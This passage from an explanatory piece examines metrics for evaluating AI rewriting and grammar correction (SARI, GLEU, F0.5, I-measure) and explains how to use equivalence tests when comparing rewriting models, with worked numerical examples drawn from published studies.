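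The last option is to keep the two scores separate and plot one against the other. None of the four systems beats another on both scores, so the graph doesn't show a single best system. People can still use it to rule out any system that scores lower than another on both. For example, a fifth system with 0.70 for preservation and 0.60 for improvement would be worse than the polisher on both. They can then choose among the rest according to what they are writing. Someone correcting a witness statement might want the light editor, and someone redrafting an advert might want the polisher.

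The winner under these rules also depends on the range of scores each metric produces. Suppose we measured preservation with an embedding model that, like ada-002, rarely gives a score below 0.7, so that a true score of 0 becomes 0.7 and a true score of 1 stays at 1. The replacer's preservation score would rise from 0.54 to 0.86 and the polisher's from 0.75 to 0.93. The replacer would then win under multiplication as well, by 0.86 to 0.69.

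It is also safer to combine the scores for each rewrite before averaging across a system's rewrites. A model that copies half its texts and replaces the other half with unrelated text could average 0.5 on both improvement and preservation without producing one useful rewrite.

The choice of rule matters most when the two qualities conflict. In the datasets that Pauli and colleagues examined, the correlation between human ratings of style change and of content preservation ranged from 0.71 for one set of simplified texts to −0.34 for reviews with reversed sentiment. In the simplified texts, rewrites rated higher on one quality tended to be rated higher on the other, so most rules would favour the same rewrites.

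No rule can help if both scores are wrong. Pauli and colleagues mention a trick from earlier research, which is to leave the source unchanged and add some words typical of the requested style. If we put "furthermore, notwithstanding" in front of the bus-lane comment, a style classifier may well classify it as formal, and a similarity metric will match nearly all of the original. A separate fluency score would probably expose the trick.

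### SARI and GLEU step by step

SARI and GLEU score the changes a rewrite makes by comparing it with the source and with a reference, which is a version a person wrote for the same task.

SARI, as Shu and colleagues define it, considers three kinds of decision:

1. **Keeping:** which words from the source did the rewrite keep, and did the reference keep them too?
2. **Adding:** which new words did the rewrite add, and are they in the reference?
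3. **Deleting:** which words did the rewrite drop, and did the reference drop them too?

For each kind, precision is the share of the rewrite's decisions that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's decisions that the rewrite made. An F1 score combines the two, as in BERTScore.

SARI is the average of the three F1 scores, usually multiplied by 100. The full metric also counts runs of several words.

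GLEU modifies BLEU, the word-overlap metric described earlier. For each run length from one to four words, it computes:

pₙ = (runs shared with the reference − runs left over from the source that the reference changed) ÷ all runs in the rewrite

It then combines the four results as BLEU does, with a penalty for rewrites shorter than the reference. *GLEU Without Tuning* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2016) introduced this version because the original formula needed a new weight whenever the number of references changed.

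The subtraction discourages copying. BLEU has no such penalty, and in a 2014 contest between twelve grammar-correction systems, it scored the uncorrected sentences higher than any system's output.

To see how the two metrics can disagree, take Rewrite A of the bus-lane comment (the grammar correction) as the reference, and add a new version:

- Rewrite D: I'm not certain the new bus lane helps everyone, but my mother gets to work quicker, so I'd retain it for now.

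It fixes the verb but also replaces three correct words. The table's scores exclude punctuation, and its SARI scores use single words.

| | SARI | GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 33 | 74 |
| Rewrite B (made formal) | 27 | 12 |
| Rewrite C ("not" deleted) | 32 | 65 |
| Rewrite D (corrected, with three needless swaps) | 57 | 61 |

The copy has an F1 of 0.98 for keeping words and 0 for adding and deleting them, so its SARI is 0.33. Rewrite D scores 0.92 for keeping. It adds four words, and only "helps" is right, so addition has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. Deletion also scores 0.40, and the average of the three is 0.57. The reference changes just one word in 22, but two-thirds of the SARI score depends on that change.

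GLEU penalizes the copy for leaving "help" in place, but the rest of the copy matches the reference. Rewrite D avoids this penalty, but each needless swap breaks up several of the longer runs of matching words. Only 8 of its 19 four-word runs match the reference.

GLEU also ranks Rewrite C, which reverses a claim and leaves the error uncorrected, above Rewrite D. SARI scores Rewrite C only a point below the copy. Rewrite B does badly on both metrics because the reference is a response to the request "fix the grammar", so these scores don't measure whether Rewrite B is a good formal version.

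### The 2023 result on JFLEG

JFLEG contains about 1,500 sentences by English learners, each with four human corrections. Shu and colleagues used it to test RewriteLM, and the two metrics disagreed in much the same way. They included two older models, InstructGPT and PEER, for comparison.

| | SARI | GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 26.7 | 40.5 |
| RewriteLM, without reinforcement learning | 56.95 | 40.38 |
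| RewriteLM, with it | 55 | 22.89 |
| PEER (11 billion parameters) | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| InstructGPT | 61.8 | 59.3 |

Both versions of RewriteLM score about twice as high on SARI as leaving the text unchanged, but on GLEU the first scores no better than unchanged text and the second scores much worse. All these models are obsolete, but the table is a good reason to distrust a paper that reports only one of the two metrics.

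The metrics don't have to conflict, since InstructGPT and PEER did well on both. The gap most likely arose because RewriteLM learned to reword heavily, while JFLEG's correctors were told to keep as much of the original as possible. Shu and colleagues took the copying scores from an earlier paper but calculated their own models' scores themselves, so differences in software or text preparation may also explain some of the gap.

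### Scoring each edit

Researchers in grammar correction usually compare lists of edits. An annotator corrects the sentence, a program extracts the edits from both the annotator's version and the system's, and the score depends on how many match. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, gives the usual formula:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's edits that match the annotator's, and recall is the share of the annotator's edits that the system made. The 0.5 in F0.5 means that precision gets twice the weight of recall.

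In the bus-lane comment, Rewrite A makes two edits: it changes "help" to "helps" and adds a comma before "so". Using those as the correct edits gives these scores:

| | Correct edits | Other edits | Missed edits | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the verb corrected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Rewrite A with "not" deleted | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Rewrite D | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
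| Rewrite C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the source | 0 | 0 | 2 | none | 0 | 0 |

The cautious system that missed the comma scores higher than Rewrite D, which corrected everything but then made further changes. F₀.₅ is designed to produce this ranking. But it counts edits regardless of how much harm they do, so an otherwise correct version that reverses the writer's claim scores higher than one that changes "mum" to "mother".

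The copy and Rewrite C also tie at 0, although the copy changes nothing and Rewrite C makes the text worse. A metric called the I-measure separates them. It takes the difference between the accuracy scores of the rewrite and a copy of the source, and scales it to lie between −1 and 1. A copy gets 0, and a rewrite that damages the text gets a negative score.

Other metrics need a similar adjustment before they can be interpreted. In the JFLEG study, uncorrected sentences scored 0 on a version of F₀.₅ and 38.2 on GLEU. CAMB16 scored 50.8 and 47.2, and human corrections, scored against each other, got 63.2 and 55.3. CAMB16's GLEU score is therefore 85% of the human score, but its gain over the uncorrected sentences is only 53% of the human gain. On F₀.₅, both figures are 80% because the uncorrected sentences score 0.

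### Minimal correction or fluent rewriting

Scoring edits requires deciding which edits are right, and researchers have long disagreed about how far a correction should go. Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues argued for fluent rewriting in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (2016). One of their examples is a student's sentence, "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." Changing "shorten" to "shortened" makes it grammatical, but few native speakers would write it. Their fluent version is "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us."

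They argued that annotators who must label every error by type look for faults that fit a label and leave awkward phrases unchanged. Labelling is also slow and expensive. They thought systems that correct whole sentences should do what a proofreader does.

In a test of what readers prefer, experts and crowd workers corrected about 1,300 sentences from student essays under two instructions. One was to make the fewest changes that would produce a grammatical sentence. The other was to change whatever was necessary for the sentence to look like a native speaker's. Other crowd workers then ranked the versions of 300 sentences by grammaticality and preservation of meaning.

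| Version | Score from the rankings |
|---|---|
| Fluent, by experts | 1.16 |
| Fluent, by crowd workers | 0.98 |
| Minimal, by experts | 0.27 |
| Minimal, by crowd workers | −0.02 |
| Original | −2.93 |

Readers clearly preferred the fluent versions. But the experts' minimal corrections achieved 78% of the improvement from the original to the best version, so most of the benefit came from fixing plain errors.

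Some of the preferred edits may also have changed the writer's meaning. When asked for fluency, crowd workers made about seven changes per sentence, compared with the experts' four, yet their scores did not differ significantly. One student wrote that it is sometimes hard to find out whether one has "these kinds of diseases", meaning hereditary ones. A crowd worker changed this to having "a genetic predisposition to disease", which isn't the same thing. Raters were told to mark down changes of meaning, but the halo effect may have hidden errors like this one.

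The case for minimal correction comes largely from teaching. Karpo and Chernodub point out that learners need to see and revise their own errors, which is hard if the whole sentence has changed. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) explains that the standard tests favour precision because they penalise a wrong correction more than a missed error.

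Minimal corrections are also easier to score than fluent rewrites. In the 2016 study, two experts produced identical minimal corrections for 39% of sentences but identical fluent ones for only 15%. A metric that compares a fluent rewrite with one or two references will therefore give low scores to many good versions.

JFLEG was a compromise between fluency and preservation. Corrected sentences were supposed to sound natural to a native speaker, but the instructions also included the rule that edits "must be conservative". In a sample of 100 corrections, 69% contained a minimal edit and 25% contained a fluent one, and 23% of the corrected sentences still sounded awkward.

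Neither side was thinking mainly of people who want to keep their own voice. "Shortened our distance" is unidiomatic but rather vivid, and the 2016 raters had no way of knowing whether the student wanted to keep it.

### Overcorrection in recent models

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes overcorrection as changing text that is already grammatical to make it more fluent. Some of those changes would be improvements under a standard that rewards fluency.

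Karpo and Chernodub found overcorrection in all seven models they tested in 2026. Their stricter prompt, which told models to make only minimal edits, raised F₀.₅ by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of them. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6. As described earlier, its precision rose and its recall fell. The two changes almost cancelled out, so F₀.₅ only went from 56.2 to 55.8 even though the model's behaviour had changed a lot.

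They also found that models edited less when they received many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it corrected them one at a time and 51% when it corrected 120 together. Precision rose, but an automatic fluency score fell. That score depends partly on the probability a language model assigns to the text, so needless changes to correct sentences can raise it.

Staruch and colleagues saw a similar conflict between tests when they gave a model more examples of correct sentences to leave alone. Its F₀.₅ on a minimal-edit test rose from 66.2 to 66.9, while its GLEU on JFLEG fell from 58.7 to 58.2. These differences are small, but which version looks better depends on the test.

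Some apparent overcorrections fix real errors. Staruch and colleagues estimate that at least 5% of the human-corrected examples in one popular dataset still contain errors that the annotators missed. Karpo and Chernodub used the same dataset for the prompt comparison above, so a model that fixed one of those errors would have lost precision.

### A training reward that demands change

Metrics can also shape a model directly, if researchers use them as a reward in training. Shu and colleagues trained the final version of RewriteLM in four steps:

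1. Two earlier versions of the model rewrote the same texts.
2. A set of rules ranked the results. It favoured rewrites that entailed the source and were entailed by it, penalised those that changed too little, and checked whether the length suited the request.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learned from these rankings to score rewrites.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted RewriteLM so that its rewrites earned higher scores.

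The penalty for small changes deals with copies, as it did when the researchers filtered their training data.

The paper gives thresholds of 0.7 for entailment in each direction and 1.2 for the edit ratio. The entailment threshold is plausible, since RewriteLM averaged 0.93 and 0.79 before this training. The edit ratio threshold is very odd for a minimum. Replacing every word with a different one gives a ratio of 1, so a rewrite could reach 1.2 only by being longer than its source. The human rewrites in the paper's test set averaged 0.71, and the final model's averaged 0.29. Either the 1.2 is a misprint or the researchers calculated that ratio on another scale.

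The training worked roughly as intended. The average edit ratio rose from 0.25 to 0.29, and entailment rose to 0.96 and 0.87. But the rewrites grew from 1.6 to 1.9 times the length of their sources. For requests only to paraphrase, they went from the same length as the source to 37% longer. Adding words is an easy way to change a text a lot while keeping everything in it, so the model may have learned to pad.

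The reward also gives no credit for leaving a good passage alone. If someone submits a clear paragraph with one spelling mistake, the best rewrite corrects only that mistake, but the rules penalise it for changing too little.

The test set has the same bias. Shu and colleagues told the writers of the reference rewrites to aim for "maximum word change". If a text already met its instruction, the writers had to treat it as the finished rewrite and compose a new source for it. For example, a formal text paired with a request for formality was given a less formal source. This almost guarantees that returning the source unchanged is never the right answer. JFLEG's correctors, by contrast, could leave sentences unchanged, and did so for 14% of them.

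One remedy would be to set the required amount of change for each text according to how much careful editors changed it. If they changed nothing, an unchanged copy would get full marks.

### Whose idea of quality counts

References and ratings always reflect somebody's taste. For formal rewrites, Shu and colleagues told their writers to make the text impersonal and to avoid "expressing subjective opinions". A writer applying this guideline to the bus-lane comment would remove "I'm not sure" and "I'd keep it", and with them the commenter's stance. If that version became the reference, models would score higher on SARI and GLEU for removing the stance too.

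Judges also disagree about whether a text needed changing at all. Two groups of researchers separately ranked the outputs of the twelve systems in the 2014 contest along with the uncorrected essays. The uncorrected essays came fifth in the ranking printed in *GLEU Without Tuning*, ahead of eight systems, but tenth in the one that Sakaguchi and colleagues used, ahead of only three.

Sakaguchi and colleagues then had crowd workers rank the same systems. The result closely matched the expert ranking they had used (a correlation of 0.88) and placed the uncorrected text ninth. But on individual comparisons, experts and crowd workers agreed little (kappa = 0.15), about half as much as members of each group agreed with one another (0.29). The two studies used somewhat different procedures, which may explain part of the gap. Experts and ordinary readers can apparently agree on which system is better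 while often disagreeing about a particular sentence.

How well a metric agrees with human judgment also depends on the kind of text. *Grammatical Error Correction* summarises a later study in which F₀.₅ had a correlation of 0.92 with human judgments of systems on learners' exam essays, but only 0.40 on Wikipedia text and 0.53 on text from Yahoo. The I-measure, which measures improvement over the unchanged text, was more consistent, with correlations of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.92 respectively. That is encouraging for anyone editing text by fluent writers, but earlier studies had found that the I-measure had no correlation with human rankings or a slightly negative one. The survey's advice to treat such comparisons with caution seems right.

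None of these correction studies asked the learners who wrote the sentences whether they preferred the minimal version or the fluent one, or whether either still expressed what they meant. Baumler and colleagues did ask people about their own letters, and most were happy with edited AI drafts that a style metric placed far from their usual writing. This suggests that writers don't always want the lightest edit.

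A better study would show the same rewrites to the author, an editor and a reader, and ask each which version they prefer. If authors chose the light editor's version and readers chose the polisher's, no formula could determine which was better. But the text goes out under the author's name, which is a good reason to let the author decide how much preservation to require.

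## Finding no difference and showing equivalence

Suppose a company wants to replace its rewriting model with a cheaper one. Both models rewrite the same 80 drafts, people rate each rewrite for content preservation from 0 to 2, and the difference between the averages isn't statistically significant. The company may be tempted to announce that the cheaper model preserves meaning just as well. But the same result could arise in three ways:

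- The two models really are about equally faithful.
- One model is worse, but 80 texts are too few to reveal it.
- One model is worse, but the raters are so inconsistent that their disagreements hide it.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that one of the most widespread mistakes in scientific papers is reading a non-significant result as "no difference". In the RewriteLM study, for example, experts gave ChatGPT and one version of RewriteLM almost identical average scores for content preservation over 80 texts, but we can't tell from the averages alone which of the three explanations is right.

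### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the true difference is zero, while an equivalence test measures the evidence against a difference large enough to matter. A small or noisy study often provides too little evidence to reject either assumption, so it neither finds a significant difference nor shows equivalence.

Showing equivalence requires a number, fixed in advance, for the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. This number is called the equivalence margin, Δ.

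The standard method comes from drug regulation. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, wanted to know how to show that two versions of a drug, such as a brand and its generic substitute, deliver the same average amount into the blood. For two rewriting models, the procedure works like this:

1. For each text, subtract the old model's rating from the new model's. The average of these differences is d.
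2. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of texts. This gives the standard error (SE), which measures how precise d is.
3. Test whether the data rule out that the new model is worse by Δ or more, using (d + Δ) ÷ SE.
4. Test whether the data rule out that it is better by Δ or more, using (Δ − d) ÷ SE.
5. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

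With 80 texts and the usual 5% significance level, each result has to be at least 1.66. Schuirmann points out that a confidence interval leads to the same decision: the models count as equivalent if the 90% interval, d ± 1.66 × SE, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at its own end. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be both below −Δ and above Δ.

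*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) brought the method to psychologists and provided a spreadsheet and software for running it. The method suits text ratings and drug comparisons equally well, because both involve estimating an average difference from noisy data.

If the company wouldn't mind the cheaper model being much better than the old one, it needs only the test in step 3, which researchers call a non-inferiority test.

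Here are two invented studies with a margin of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the paired differences:

| | 80 texts | 400 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference (new − old) | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Standard error | 0.067 | 0.030 |
| p-value for a difference | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| p-value against "worse by 0.15 or more" | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| p-value against "better by 0.15 or more" | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
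| 90% interval | −0.21 to 0.01 | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| Significant difference? | no | yes |
| Equivalent within 0.15? | no | yes |

The study with 80 texts is inconclusive because the new model could be as good as the old one or worse by 0.20, which is more than the company said it would accept.

The study with 400 texts shows that the new model is slightly worse and also that the models are equivalent within the margin. Both can be true because the new model very probably loses a little more content, but the extra loss is smaller than the amount the company had decided would matter. If the company had reported only the p-values for a difference, the inconclusive study would have looked like better news than this one, even though only this one shows that the loss is acceptably small.

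### Why enough power doesn't rescue a non-significant result

Before equivalence tests became standard, many drug researchers used a study's power to judge equivalence. Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. If a study had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin and found no significant difference, they concluded that the drugs were equivalent.

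This sounds reasonable, but Schuirmann shows that it can penalise a study for being precise. In one example the margin is 20 units, and two small studies both observe a difference of 10:

| Standard error | Argument from power | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | equivalent | equivalence not shown |
| 2 | not equivalent | equivalent |

The argument from power rejects equivalence in the more precise study because the difference is significantly above zero, even though that study gives much better evidence that the difference is below 20. The less precise study passes because a difference of 10 isn't statistically significant in it.

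### How many texts a study needs

If the two models are truly equal, the number of texts that gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence is roughly:

n = 8.56 × (standard deviation ÷ margin)²

The 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.282)², which combines the 5% significance level with the 80% power. The invented studies would each need 8.56 × (0.6 ÷ 0.15)² = 137 texts. With 80 texts, two identical models would pass the equivalence test less than half the time.

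A study needs more texts if the new model is slightly worse, because the true difference is then closer to the edge of the margin:

| True difference | Texts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 137 |
| −0.05 | 223 |
| −0.10 | 890 |

Non-inferiority is a little cheaper to show. If the models are equal, it takes about 99 texts instead of 137.

For the same reason, a study with inconsistent raters needs more texts. If better instructions halved the standard deviation to 0.3, about 34 texts would be enough to show equivalence between two equal models. A researcher with a fixed budget might therefore do better to spend some of it on training raters than on collecting more drafts.

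### Tiny differences that fail the test

Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, had 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland read short news excerpts. Some read journalists' articles, some read ChatGPT's rewrites of them, and others read articles ChatGPT had generated from a headline and, where there was one, an introductory summary. Participants rated the text, then learned how it had been produced and said how willing they would be to read AI-generated news in future. All answers were on scales from 1 to 5, with an equivalence margin of 0.20.

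The table compares the people who read rewritten articles with those who read the journalists' own:

| | Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.015 | 0.055 | −0.08 to 0.11 | yes |
| Willingness to read AI news in future | 0.010 | 0.124 | −0.19 to 0.21 | no |

The smaller difference failed the equivalence test because its estimate was less precise. People's willingness to read AI news varied about twice as much as their opinions of the articles. With a standard error of 0.124, no result could have passed, because even a difference of exactly zero would have had an interval slightly wider than the margin. Gilardi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences, not to show equivalence. They would have needed more than three times as many participants to have a good chance of showing equivalence on this question.

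Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a similar near miss in *TextSeal*. They developed a watermark for Meta and wanted to show that it doesn't make answers worse. The watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that software can detect. For each of 6,000 questions in five languages, three people compared a watermarked answer with an unwatermarked one. They could prefer either answer, or call both equally good or equally bad.

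Overall, the watermarked answer won 643 comparisons and lost 620, and the rest counted as ties. The difference of 0.4 percentage points had a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.4, well within the margin of 5 points. Four of the languages also passed the equivalence test separately. In Arabic, the watermarked answer won 201 of 1,000 comparisons and lost 181. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.33), but equivalence wasn't established either (p = 0.062), because the interval reached 5.2 points.

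The same 2-point gap would have passed in Chinese, where only 158 of the 1,000 comparisons had a winner, against 382 in Arabic. The more wins and losses there are, the less certain the gap between them is.

Sander and colleagues regard the 4,737 ties as direct evidence that people couldn't tell the answers apart, but in 706 of them the three raters chose three different options. Only two of the four options express no preference, so at least one rater in each of those cases must have preferred one of the answers. Counting these cases as ties makes the raters appear to agree more than they did.

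### Equivalent scores for different texts

Even a successful equivalence test shows equivalence only in what the ratings measure. In a study by Gilardi and colleagues, readers rated articles generated by ChatGPT as equivalent in credibility to journalists' articles. The readers had no source to check the articles against, so their ratings don't show that the articles were equally accurate. One generated article, about cheaper bus passes in the Swiss town of Schaffhausen, reports a survey of passengers and quotes one of them. ChatGPT had seen only the headline and summary, so it apparently made up the survey and the quote.

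In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional translators to score each segment of Korean translations of English documents from 0 to 100. Some translations came from a single system, while others switched between systems from one segment to the next.

The mixed documents could sound very odd. Korean verb endings mark how formal a speaker is being, and in one passage three consecutive sentences went from plain to formal to casually polite. But the mixed documents scored slightly higher, by 1.00 point. The 90% interval, from −0.04 to 2.05, is within the margin of 3.

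The researchers also showed three other raters 102 pairs of passages and asked which passage in each pair read like the work of a single translator. The raters picked the right one in 89 pairs. So people could notice the change of voice when asked about it, but it hardly affected the scores, even though the translators' instructions told them to mark down inconsistent terms and levels of formality.

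An equivalence test protects against mistaking a small or noisy study for evidence of equality, but a scale that misses the problem makes the test easier to pass. If raters gave every rewrite a 2 out of 2, the interval for the difference between any two models would shrink to a single point at zero, and the models would count as equivalent. Including rewrites with known damage, as a good test of an LLM judge does, would expose this flaw in the scale.

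Kim and colleagues also wanted to show that the systems ranked in the same order on both kinds of document. They had required the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval to be at least 0.667. The correlation was 0.78, but the interval ran from 0.54 to 0.91. They acknowledge missing the threshold and rely more on a comparison of groups of similar systems. But they put systems in the same group when the difference between them wasn't significant, which again treats finding no difference as showing equivalence.

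### Choosing the margin

Schuirmann insists that experts in the subject, not statisticians, should choose the margin. Generic drugs have a standard range. Tomek and colleagues explain that the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Rewriting has no such standard, so researchers have to decide what loss of content would matter and to whom.

On a scale from 0 to 2, a margin of 0.15 is equivalent to 15 more rewrites in every 100 dropping from "preserved" to "partly preserved", or 7 or 8 more dropping from "preserved" to "lost". Someone who finds that too many would need a smaller margin, but halving it to 0.075 would raise the number of texts needed from 137 to about 548.

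Many researchers use a fraction of the standard deviation instead. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* compares original tests with ones ChatGPT wrote. The researchers found no earlier work on what difference would be meaningful, so they chose 0.20 standard deviations, a conventional "small" effect. Kim and colleagues justify their 3 points partly in the same way.

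If the margin is a fraction of the standard deviation, inconsistent raters increase both the standard deviation and the margin in points, so a careless study ends up with a looser standard than a careful one. If a study instead uses a fixed number of points for several questions, the margin can be a different fraction of the standard deviation for each. The 0.20-point margin in the news study was about a third of a standard deviation for the separate ratings of expertise, readability and credibility, but only about a sixth for willingness to read AI news.

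Another approach takes the margin from an earlier study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which repeats an experiment on brain stimulation, sets the margin at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For the invented study with 80 texts, this would give a margin of about 0.10. If a larger study ruled out differences of that size or larger, the smaller study would have had less than a 33% chance of detecting any real difference. This helps in judging the earlier evidence, but what a previous study could detect doesn't matter to a writer.

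It also matters whether the equivalence test was planned before the results were seen. In *Vocabulary Learning During Reading*, the researchers took their margin from a review of earlier experiments, but they openly report that they added the test after seeing their results. Taking a margin from published work leaves less room to choose a convenient number, but a researcher who already knows the interval can usually find a respectable argument for a margin slightly wider than it.

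The choice can change the conclusion completely. Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021), in *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, machine-translated a collection of English summaries into seven languages. They tested whether automatic scores matched human ratings as well after translation as before, and tried three margins because they had no strong reason to prefer one:

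| Margin for the difference between correlations | Equivalent | After correcting for the many tests |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed 0.05 | 56% | 31% |
| The largest difference between individual experts | 42% | 28% |
| The standard deviation between individual experts | 17% | 8% |

With the same data, a researcher could report that a majority of the results survived translation or that hardly any did.

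The watermark study's results also depend on the margin. With a margin of 3 points instead of 5, only English and Hindi would have passed, although the overall result would still hold. Kim and colleagues report that their translation results also held with margins of 5 and 7 points, but this adds no evidence, because an interval that fits within 3 points always fits within a wider margin. A smaller margin would have tested the result, and with 2 points the main comparison would have failed.

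Three points is also a fairly large difference on their scale. For the documents by a single system, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 91.97 and GPT-4.1 averaged 89.16. The researchers put these systems in different groups because the 2.81-point gap was significant, although they treat a larger difference as negligible elsewhere.

### Several ratings of the same text

If five people rate each of 80 texts, the study has 400 ratings of each model but only 80 texts. Treating the ratings as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

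Suppose one person's paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, and so a variance (its square) of 0.36. Say that 0.16 of this comes from real differences between texts and 0.20 from the raters' inconsistency. Averaging five people's ratings divides only the second part by five, so the variance of the averages is 0.16 + 0.20 ÷ 5 = 0.20. If the new model is 0.10 worse on average, the two ways of calculating the interval give:

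| | Standard error | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 "independent" ratings | 0.030 | −0.149 to −0.051 | yes |
| 80 texts, averaged over raters | 0.050 | −0.18 to −0.02 | no |

The mistake turns a failure into a narrow success. Extra raters still help, but only up to a point. Even with unlimited raters, a study would need about 61 texts for an 80% chance of showing that two equal models are equivalent.

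Texts can also come in clusters. Kim and colleagues' 18,420 ratings came from only ten translators and 23 documents. To calculate the interval for the rankings, they repeatedly drew random sets of whole documents, because drawing single segments would have understated the uncertainty. They don't describe a similar adjustment for the main comparison of scores, so its interval may be too narrow.

The raters are a sample too. A lenient rater has little effect on a paired comparison, since the leniency applies to both models. But a rater who likes one model's style may favour it on every text, and more texts won't remove that bias. To draw conclusions about readers in general, the analysis has to allow for differences between raters, for example with a mixed-effects model like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues used for posts.

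### Scales with only a few steps

Averaging scores treats a drop from 2 to 1 as equal to a drop from 1 to 0. On a scale for meaning, the first drop might be a missing detail and the second a reversed argument. Few writers would consider two missing details as bad as one reversed argument.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, faced the same problem with a three-point scale. They studied topic models, which are programs that find themes in large collections of documents, and people rated how well the words in each theme belonged together. For part of the analysis, the researchers used ordered probit regression, which assumes that each rater has a continuous impression of quality and gives a higher score whenever it passes a threshold. The method estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps between scores needn't be equal. Using it changed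 which automatic metrics appeared to match the ratings best.

They also simulated ratings in advance and found that they needed at least 15 people per theme for a 90% chance of detecting the differences they expected. Two influential earlier studies had used eight. Simulation is also a good way to plan an equivalence test on a short scale, because when nearly every score is a 2, averages may behave less regularly than the formula for the number of texts assumes.

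A simpler option is to avoid averages and use a test based on how often one group's scores exceed the other's, which uses only the order of the scores. The free calculator from Tomek and colleagues includes such a test. The researcher then has to set the margin as a probability. For example, two models might count as equivalent if a rewrite by one scores higher than a rewrite by the other between 45% and 55% of the time, with ties counting as half.

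### The Bayesian alternative

A p-value of 0.23 doesn't mean there is a 23% chance that the new model is worse by 0.15 or more. Many people want a probability of that kind, and Bayesian statistics can supply one. The researcher starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the study, and updates it with the ratings.

For the two invented studies, the probability that the true difference is within 0.15 would be:

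| Prior | 80 texts | 400 texts |
|---|---|---|
| All differences equally plausible | 77% | 99.6% |
| Centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 93% | 99.9% |

The 77% is more informative than "equivalence not shown", because the company can see from it that the models are probably close enough, but that assuming so would be a considerable risk.

Critics object that the answer depends on the prior. With 80 texts, someone who expected the models to be similar gets a probability of 93%, and a company that wanted to switch models would have an incentive to choose that prior. A fixed rule based on the Bayesian probability also isn't guaranteed to wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time, which may be what a regulator cares about most. Supporters reply that the prior is at least stated openly and that researchers can report results for several priors. With 400 texts, the choice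 of prior barely affects the result.

This method still needs a margin, but another Bayesian tool, the Bayes factor, doesn't. It compares how well the data fit a difference of exactly zero with how well they fit a range of other differences. The result depends heavily on the range chosen. If the alternative is a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratings from the study with 80 texts favour zero by about 2.5 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same ratings favour a difference by about 1.2 to 1.

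### Equal averages and rare reversals

An equivalence test on averages compares two models, and says nothing about whether a particular rewrite means the same as its source. Suppose the two models get these ratings for 80 texts:

| | Preserved (2) | Partly preserved (1) | Lost (0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 8 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Model B | 76 | 0 | 4 | 1.90 |

If the damaged rewrites all come from different texts, the 90% interval for the difference is −0.10 to 0.10, so the models are equivalent within a margin of 0.15. But Model B destroys the meaning of one text in twenty, which Model A never does, so someone sending a complaint to their landlord has good reason to prefer Model A.

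Serious errors therefore need a separate count, and even a count of zero doesn't rule out an error rate high enough to matter. If a model reverses a claim in a proportion p of texts, the chance of seeing no reversals in 80 texts is (1 − p)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 3.7%, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is 3.7%. At that rate, a person who had 50 emails rewritten would send about two that reversed something they meant, unless they caught the mistakes.

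When no text contains a reversal, dividing 3 by the number of texts approximates the upper limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 texts without a reversal, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the 80 texts contained a reversal, the upper limit would rise from 3.7% to 5.8%.

These limits hold only if the raters notice every reversal. If they notice only half, finding none in 80 texts is compatible with a rate of up to 7.4%. The texts must also resemble the ones people will submit, since results from 80 polite emails are little evidence about sarcastic posts.

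Showing that two models have equivalent rates of reversal takes even more work. If both reverse a claim in 2% of texts and the margin is 1 percentage point, a study that gives each model different texts needs about 3,400 rewrites from each for 80% power. Few researchers could pay people to read that many carefully. More realistically, software could flag suspicious rewrites for people to check. People would also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many reversals the software missed.

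## Making a rewriting model keep more of the original

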